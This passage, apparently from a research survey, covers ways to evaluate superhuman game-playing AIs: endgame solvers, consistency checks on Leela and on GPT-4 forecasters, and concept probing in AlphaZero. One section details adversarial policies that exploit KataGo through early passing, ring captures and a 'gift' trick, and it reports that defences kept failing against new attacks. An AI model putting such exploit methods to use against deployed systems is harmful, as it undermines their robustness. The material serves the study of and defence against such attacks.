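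More search did not fix the problem. As the limit increased from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo never found that move, even with 200,000 visits, and kept switching between three losing moves. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, although White is certain to win.

Some of KataGo's apparent weaknesses depend on the standard used to judge its moves. The solver can also identify the move that gains the most according to the mathematical theory of such endgames. In the simplified problems where one such move existed, the network always chose a winning move but chose the most valuable one only 73 per cent of the time. A program that mainly tries to win has little reason to prefer a larger gain, so the 73 per cent result is better evidence about its understanding of Go than about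 its ability to win from these positions.

These problems are also unusual because they were designed so that half a point decides the result, and many contain long corridors with moves of almost equal value. KataGo's success rate on them is therefore not an estimate of how often it errs in ordinary games.

### Connect Four and Chomp from the first move

Whole games can also serve as tests if they are small enough. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed the result of each of the game's roughly 4.5 trillion positions in 47 hours on a single processor core. The first player can win by starting in the centre, but the best defence delays the win until the 41st of the 42 discs.

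In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on this game and on Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

The Chomp oracle gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that none of the positions reachable in one move has. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its number is 0. On a board of two by two squares, the calculation goes like this:

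| Squares left | Numbers of the positions one can move to | Grundy number |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poisoned square | None (no safe move) | 0 |
| The poisoned square and one neighbour | 0 | 1 |
| The poisoned square and both neighbours | 1, 1 | 0 |
| The full board | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

The first player therefore wins by taking the bottom-right square. The opponent has to take one of the two neighbours, and the first player takes the other, leaving the opponent only the poisoned square.

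The same idea works on any square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then mirrors each of the opponent's moves. Kong and colleagues' agent did this in the games they print for the 9×9 and 10×10 boards. Adding one column breaks the symmetry. Only two opening moves win on the 9×10 board, and only one wins on the 10×11 board.

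A second version of the agents received oracle labels through an extra training term that pushed the policy output towards the oracle's moves. The search and the value targets stayed the same. The agents then played themselves, with 60 games for each version and board.

| Game | Ordinary training: moves matching the oracle | Perfect games | With oracle labels: moves matching | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
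| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

With ordinary training, the agents got the opening move wrong in every game on both Chomp boards. Most of their correct moves came later, when few squares were left.

The Connect Four figure of 78.5 per cent is not comparable with Leela's figures, because the Connect Four oracle is stricter than the one in the chess studies and accepts only the fastest win or the slowest loss. Kong and colleagues print one game of the ordinary agent with the oracle's score for each move, so the moves can also be judged by whether they changed the result. The agent missed the oracle's choice on 8 of 39 moves. Three of those misses only made a win slower or a loss faster, but the other five changed the result, starting with the first disc, which turned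 a won game into a lost one. The agent was therefore far from perfect by either standard.

### Perfect games without perfect play

Perfect games don't show how an agent would play in positions that its own games never reach, so Kong and colleagues also tested the agents on positions reached by random moves. The agent that had played 60 perfect games of 10×11 Chomp chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 such positions. On the 9×10 board, all 34 moves chosen from random positions were correct, but 26 of 60 full games contained mistakes.

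*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes between a "champion", which wins from the usual starting position, and an "expert", which also finds the right move in other positions. The agent on the larger board looks like a champion, but even that slightly overstates the evidence, because it played all 60 games against itself, and a different opponent might have led it into positions it could not handle.

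The samples of random positions are very small. In Connect Four, the ordinary agent matched the oracle in 33 of 56 positions, or 58.9 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The full games contain over 2,000 moves, but moves within a game are closely related, and each set of 60 games came from only three training runs.

AlphaZero's method may still be able to master Connect Four. Neumann and Gros report that their largest Connect Four networks came close to optimal play. Kong and colleagues' agents learned from 14,000 games of Connect Four or 7,000 of Chomp, while the well-known programs learned from millions. Kong and colleagues also compared their agents only with oracles and with each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the agents were superhuman.

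The evidence on Leela and KataGo has the opposite weakness. Those programs are certainly superhuman, but the tests cover only the last stage of a game. Small endgames should be easier than the middle of a game because a search can reach the end, but they should also be harder for the network because they are probably rarer in training. We therefore can't infer from the endgame results alone how often Leela errs on move 20. Averages over all legal positions also include many that no sensible game would produce.

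### Looking for the cause of the errors

Zhou and Riis suspect that agents have trouble with games like Chomp because these games depend on something that is hard for neural networks to learn. Their main example is Nim, in which players take counters from heaps and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move is losing if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3, for example, are 01, 10 and 11, so the player to move is losing. Changing the size of any one heap reverses this result, and if one heap is hidden, the others provide no information about who is winning. In chess or Go, seeing part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. Zhou and Riis's AlphaZero-style agents failed at Nim once there were more than a few heaps.

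The Chomp results point to the training signal instead. The same kind of network with the same search played perfectly on the 10×11 board once it had oracle labels, so it could represent the right moves, at least for the lines it played. Ordinary training has no such labels and relies on the results of the agent's own games, which can mislead. In the Connect Four games, 814 positions were lost for the player to move according to the oracle, but that player won from 117 of them because the opponent made a mistake. In training, a result like that trains the value output to rate a lost position as won. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the share of such positions was slightly higher for the agent with oracle labels, which played better.

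Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, also found that the choice of training target matters. Their simpler method uses no tree search in training and, like a DQN, sets each target from the network's own estimates one move ahead. In Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, it learned more accurate values than their AlphaZero agents, even when those agents ran 512 simulations per move. DQNs tend to overestimate values, but Boige and colleagues saw no sign of runaway overestimation here. They suggest, but have not tested, that this is because the sign changes with each step back through the game, so one player's overestimate becomes the other's underestimate.

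The oracles don't show why the errors occur. Haque and colleagues could trace Leela's king move to c3 to the network's value for a drawn position only because they had also recorded figures from the search. Explaining why the network valued that position so highly would require examining its weights, which the tablebase doesn't describe.

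## Finding errors in superhuman chess and Go programs without knowing the best move

For most of a chess or Go game, no tablebase or solver can identify the best move, but we can sometimes prove that a program has made an error because two of its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this idea to test chess programs and language models. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers call it metamorphic testing.

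### Two answers that cannot both be right

Let f be the program and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ its inputs. The tester needs a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between their correct answers. The program is consistent if, for all inputs,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\bigr)$$

A person has to be able to check P and Q, but nobody has to know the correct answers themselves.

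For example, suppose White is to move and has an extra knight on c3. If we swap the colours of all the pieces and flip the board from top to bottom, Black is to move and has an extra knight on c6. Nothing has changed for the player whose turn it is, so both positions have the same true value. Here P is "$x_2$ is the mirror image of $x_1$" and Q is "the two values are equal". If a program evaluates the first position at 0.6 and the second at 0.2, the two errors add up to at least 0.4 whatever the true value is, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. In general, if the evaluations differ by d, at least one is off by at least d/2. The difference doesn't show which evaluation is wrong, and both may be.

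### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela, using 400 simulations per position and its usual evaluation scale from −1 to 1. The first was the mirror check. The second compared the values before and after a forced move, which cannot change the result. The third made the same comparison for Leela's recommended move, which should leave the value about the same if the move is as good as Leela's evaluation implies. The fourth rotated or reflected the board, which works only without pawns or castling, because pawns move in one direction.

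| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Position mirrored | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

The rates are hard to compare. The rotation check used randomly generated positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, while the other three used positions from a database of real games. The rotation check also counted the largest difference among several versions of the same board, so each position had several chances to fail.

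Some individual failures were severe. In one position from a master game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0, because the move let White force checkmate. Here a person can check the mate and so tell that the first estimate was wrong.

Searching with eight times as many simulations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. At that rate, halving the failures takes roughly two to four times as many simulations.

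Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions to increase the inconsistency. With 1,600 simulations per evaluation, 0.09 per cent of the positions it found had an inconsistency above 0.75, compared with 0.01 per cent of random positions. A second run reached 0.2 per cent. But the algorithm found fewer small inconsistencies than random sampling did. Like the search for a humanoid robot's falls, it finds serious failures faster but doesn't measure how common they are.

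Stockfish also failed all four checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which uses the symmetries of chess to test language models, describes later tests in which Stockfish was much more consistent. Those tests used deeper searches, positions from real games and different versions of the program.

### Consistently wrong

Leela's conflicting evaluations indicate an error even if both accurately predict the results of its own games, which is what its network learned to do. Both could be accurate if Leela plays worse when the board is rotated, because it would then win less often from the rotated position. But perfect play gives the same result from both positions, so Leela must be making mistakes in at least one of them.

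Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because a program that valued every position at 0 would pass all four and be useless. Like the Bellman error, the forced-move check misses errors that are the same before and after the move, because they cancel. Comparing a position with its mirror image would also miss an error if Leela overrated both equally. The failures therefore show only a minimum amount of error in the positions tested, and most don't reveal the right move.

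### A weak player that beats KataGo

The rules of a game provide another way to find errors. An optimal player who takes each colour equally often would score at least half the points against any opponent. A program that keeps losing to some opponent must therefore be making mistakes, even if nobody knows the best moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that repeatedly beat KataGo.

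Their program, the adversary, started from a random network and learned much as KataGo did. But it played every game against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, a few stranded enemy stones were enough to cancel the points for a large area, although human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. KataGo did lose these games, but only under those rules. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

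They then trained a second adversary, which doesn't depend on passing. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour even on high-end home hardware.

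The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, so finding the weakness took a lot of computation even though using it requires little skill.

### The ring

In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills all the empty points next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save its stones but usually doesn't, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

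People can learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. By contrast, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026) reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. KataGo can therefore be far stronger than people in ordinary games and still misjudge positions that a beginner would understand.

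A lost game shows that there was a mistake but not where, though in these games an expert could find it. Pelrine's team took the last position that KataGo could still have won in each of ten games and reran the program with more search. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. In five other positions, from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

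### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. KataGo is a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice, making the group look safer than it is. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so training would seldom have corrected the mistake.

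Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring was responsible by moving or recolouring one or two stones to break it, while leaving the winner, the best move and the safety of each group unchanged. KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically. This is also a consistency check, but it points towards a cause because the two positions differ in little except the ring.

They then compared the network's internal activity in the two kinds of position. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the entire board. The same channels also differed between this network and a later version that had trained on rings. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

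The channels in layer 26 clearly respond to rings, but the error may begin earlier, since the older and newer networks already differed noticeably by about layer 21. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels but report no such experiment. Their evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that the Sokoban agent uses its plans, and it doesn't confirm that KataGo counts liberties twice.

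Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution caused the weakness by training a Go program with a transformer, a kind of network that can directly combine information from distant points. The program reached about the level of the best human players, but a retrained adversary beat it with the same kind of trick. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, but the result shows only that the weakness doesn't require convolution. The transformer could have learned a similar shortcut, since it also trained on its own games, where large rings are probably just as rare.

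### Defences that stopped the last attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 of its games against a new version searching only 32 visits per move. But after more training against the defended networks, the adversary won again. The later attacks and defences went much the same way:

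| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolution | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

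In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. KataGo learned to win over 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it had trained on. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. But KataGo evidently learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. The different versions of the trick look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to stop.

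None of these win rates measures how often KataGo makes mistakes against ordinary opponents. In almost every game, the adversary produces a large ring that isn't already safe, but Wu roughly estimates that such rings appear in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games.

### Language models that contradict themselves

Forecasts also can't be checked against the correct answer until the outcome is known. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 1, but in 10.9 per cent of cases the sum was off by more than 0.2. Differently worded versions of the same question produced answers more than 0.2 apart in 12.5 per cent of cases. Randomness explained only part of this, since repeating a question without rewording it produced less than a fifth as many large differences.

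They then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. This reduced large negation errors to 2.9 per cent but did not make the model more consistent in general, since large differences between rewordings rose to 17.3 per cent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by how much money one could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election and will trade at those prices, one can sell it a $1 bet on each party for a total of $1.20. At most one bet pays out, so the seller makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. (The paper uses a more elaborate market, in which prices move as people trade.)

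To test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues used questions whose answers were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower scores are better. One check tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both. Violations of this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the forecasters that violated it more tended to be slightly more accurate. The study covered only a few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster could pass several of the checks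 by answering 50 per cent to everything.

Training models to forecast doesn't necessarily remove the contradictions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced a small model's violations on most consistency checks, by 75 per cent in one case, but increased its negation violations by 46 per cent. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares 26 models on reworded statistics questions and finds that newer ones tend to be more consistent. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on checks among the possible outcomes of one event. For example, a model should give bitcoin no higher a chance of ending the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Consistency is harder to maintain when a model answers related questions separately.

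Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found such contradictions in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. They compared several ways of correcting them:

| Correction | Change in contradictions | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without extra training | −100% | +4.0% |
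| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −83% to −90% | −9.3% |

The second method removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, while the third left some contradictions but improved accuracy the most. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. Most of the gain therefore depended on the evidence and arguments behind the forecasts.

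## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Consistency checks can expose a superhuman program's mistakes, but they reveal little about what the program has learned that people don't know. AlphaZero is an especially interesting case because it learned chess without seeing any human games. Researchers first searched its network for ideas that chess players already had. Later they tried to extract new ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

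### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote 116 functions and added the terms Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position, such as material, mobility and king safety. A computer can calculate the labels for all these concepts, so the researchers could train linear probes, like those for the Sokoban agent's moves, on up to 100,000 positions per concept.

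The researchers trained separate probes for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and for successive points in its training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps. In later versions of the network, accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The network learned chess in much the order a beginner does. Material began to influence its evaluations by 2,000 steps, while king safety and mobility mattered little until about 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games that successive versions played against each other. He found that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material and that later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

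The labels can be misleading. The researchers examined the largest errors of a probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 positions, the probe rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not account for such exchanges because Stockfish's search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead by itself. The probe's apparent errors in these positions probably reflect information that the network computed but the label lacked.

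Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as training went on, then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger. The network may have stopped using the idea or developed a better version of it, and a probe for the old version can't show which happened. Probes also find only concepts that somebody has already defined. When McGrath and colleagues split the network's activity into factors without using labels, they could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

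### Finding a direction nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activity. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates best with a line it rates lower. If the first line is rated higher because it leads to something useful, such as more active pieces, the network's activity should have a larger component in some direction during that line than during the other.

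Let $z_t^+$ be the activity of one layer after t moves of the better line and $z_t^-$ the activity after t moves of the worse one. The program looks for the vector v that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries and T is the length of the lines. Minimising this sum sets most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The problem is convex, meaning that any solution that can't be improved by small changes is also the best overall. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so the calculation needs a minimum gap, say 1, between the two sides.)

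Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Subtracting their values in the worse line from those in the better line gives 2, 1 and −4 after the first move, and 2, −3 and 4 after the second. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives a gap of 1 after both moves, and every other vector that does so has a larger sum of absolute values. This vector uses only the first number, which is the only one that was higher in the better line both times.

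Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branch off later, reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something, and skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. To find positions that might involve advanced ideas, they took two versions of AlphaZero whose ratings differed by 75 points and chose positions where the two preferred different moves.

One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 numbers, far more than the conditions from a single position, so some vector will almost always satisfy those conditions. Finding one is therefore not good evidence of a concept by itself, and the researchers had to test whether each vector also applied to other positions.

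### Which candidates survived

For each vector, the researchers looked for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They then used the prototypes to teach a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

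The students learned much more from the prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. But they also improved more on random positions than the control students did. The prototypes evidently improved their chess in general, so a student's improvement doesn't show that it learned one particular idea.

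This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then tested the remaining vectors for novelty by trying to rebuild each one from the main directions of the network's activity, first on human games and then on AlphaZero's own. A vector passed only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, however many directions the researchers used. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

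The novelty test measures whether a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. A concept could therefore pass even if grandmasters already understand it but seldom get a chance to play it. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which biased the comparison in favor of those games.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the human study were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Kramnik had analysed AlphaZero's games for the earlier study, so at least one participant knew its style well.

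Each player had three or four concepts to learn, different from those of the other players. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged to the same concept or described any concept in words. According to the preprint, they had two hours for the first set, one hour to study the solutions and two hours for the second set. A correct move counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

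| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as +6, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If the puzzles were equally hard and independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 50.

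The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this is too small, because whole-number changes with that average and that split of gains, ties and losses have a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper implies.

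### A bishop that takes a detour

In one puzzle from the first set, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first. Black then attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

In one of AlphaZero's lines, Black's pawn move from h7 to h6 matters four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, or nine points for six by the usual count. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White has the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

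Schut and colleagues think this concept is roughly the use of tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a lasting advantage, often by placing one's own pieces better. They wrote this description themselves, because the method produces only a vector and a set of positions. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and five moves later sacrifices a pawn on the other side of the board. The researchers acknowledge that the link between the two positions may not be obvious. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

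In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blogger doubts that the players were missing a concept. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses, and the blogger suggests that they often see the right idea but reject it because they miss a critical move. In this puzzle, a player might well have considered the bishop's detour without seeing the queen sacrifice that helps justify it. AlphaZero's advantage would then be better calculation, which a few examples can hardly teach.

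### Practice, surprise or understanding

The study had no human control group, so it can't show why the grandmasters improved. They may have learned the concepts, got used to this kind of puzzle, or received an easier second set, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Schut and colleagues add that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with experienced grandmasters, who look for such moves anyway. But the player who failed all 12 of the first puzzles apparently wasn't finding them, and that player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers.

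A separate control group of world-class players would be hard to recruit, but each player could have served as their own control by studying the solutions for two concepts and then taking a test on four. A larger improvement on the two taught concepts would be evidence that the player had learned something specific to those concepts, while a similar improvement on all four would point to practice or a change of attitude.

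In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) teach simple chess tactics to online workers, using better controls than the grandmaster study. All participants see the recommended move after a mistake. One group gets no explanation, another gets an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous"), and a third is told what the move does, such as attacking the king and a rook at once. They conclude that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality. The grandmasters' remarks that AlphaZero's ideas were "clever" and "very interesting" are therefore weak evidence that the grandmasters understood those ideas. A comparable placebo for grandmasters would be an hour with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

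*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses an older standard from the computer scientist Donald Michie. He called a program's learning "ultra-strong" if the program could teach people what it had learned, so that they performed better than they could by studying the data alone. Testing this with the grandmasters would require comparing the effect of studying AlphaZero's solutions with the effect of spending an extra hour on the same puzzles without them. Outsiders could run this test because the puzzles are public, although AlphaZero's code and games are not. No such test seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

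Finding the right move requires calculation as well as knowledge of the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which a person predicts whether the machine's concept is present in new positions. A grandmaster who could reliably pick out positions that contain the bishop-detour concept would have learned to recognise it, even if they missed the queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues did not ask the players in their study to sort positions this way.

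Even if grandmasters scored perfectly on that test, the concept might not explain why AlphaZero chose its moves. The puzzles show which moves AlphaZero prefers, and people could learn a useful pattern from them that has little to do with how the network chose those moves.

### AlphaZero's move as the answer key

The study counts a move as right if AlphaZero chose it. This is sensible because AlphaZero is far stronger than the grandmasters, but AlphaZero-style programs make mistakes even in small endings where tablebases give the answer. The method also selects positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. The stronger version's move is therefore more likely to be right, but it may not be right in every puzzle.

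According to the preprint, the researchers checked the puzzles by having AlphaZero play them out against itself. This shows how well a move works when AlphaZero plays both sides, so it could miss any misjudgement that both sides share. The grandmasters did not always accept the answers. One disputed AlphaZero's choice of g4 in one position.

A position may also have more than one good move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the probabilities the networks assigned to moves in a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two networks assigned 89 and 93 per cent to a knight move, while the other two assigned 86 and 89 per cent to a pawn move. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. If this position were used as a puzzle, the move marked correct would depend on which network supplied the answer.

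A move that is best for AlphaZero may also be wrong for a person. The bishop's detour, for example, is worth more to a player who will find the queen sacrifice than to one who won't. Researchers could test whether the teaching helps grandmasters win by having them play on from such positions against opponents of their own strength. The results would measure the move's value under the grandmasters' own policy, which agreement with AlphaZero doesn't measure.

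### When human labels run out

Human chess concepts describe players of human strength well. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 of them to study Maia-2, a network that imitates people at different skill levels. In 93.6 per cent of a set of positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating weaker players, at least one of these concepts marks something that the weaker players mishandle and the stronger ones get right. It is fairly easy to find one that fits among 172 concepts, but the list covers most of what separates a weak human player from a better one.

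There is no comparable list of concepts for programs stronger than people. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) improves on simple probing by measuring which concepts each layer's favoured moves would increase, as well as what information the layer contains. But its concepts come from Stockfish 8, released in 2016, partly to keep the results comparable with those of McGrath and colleagues. Other researchers avoid fixed lists by using sparse autoencoders, networks that split another network's activity into many features. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), this has recovered properties of the board such as where the pieces are. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, which is easy for a knight's location but much harder for an idea that no player has had.

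In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) claim that human concepts become weaker in the later layers of a chess network. They probed for six concepts, such as control of the centre, in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers, but mostly only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's processing becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

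This goes too far, because Lomasov and colleagues compared layers of a single network, not stronger networks with weaker ones. The last layers have to choose a move and may drop information they no longer need. They also found that the probes did worse on Chess960, in which the pieces start in random places. But this network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so that result is weak evidence about superhuman knowledge. Although it covers only one concept, the threats measure in AlphaZero is better evidence that human labels fit less well as a program improves, because it compares versions of the same network as it grew stronger.

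Several later papers treat the grandmaster study as proof that people can learn a machine's new ideas, although Schut and colleagues call their result only a proof of concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the concepts as "alien, but learnable" and argues that people need new words for such ideas. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the study as a case of AI teaching people.

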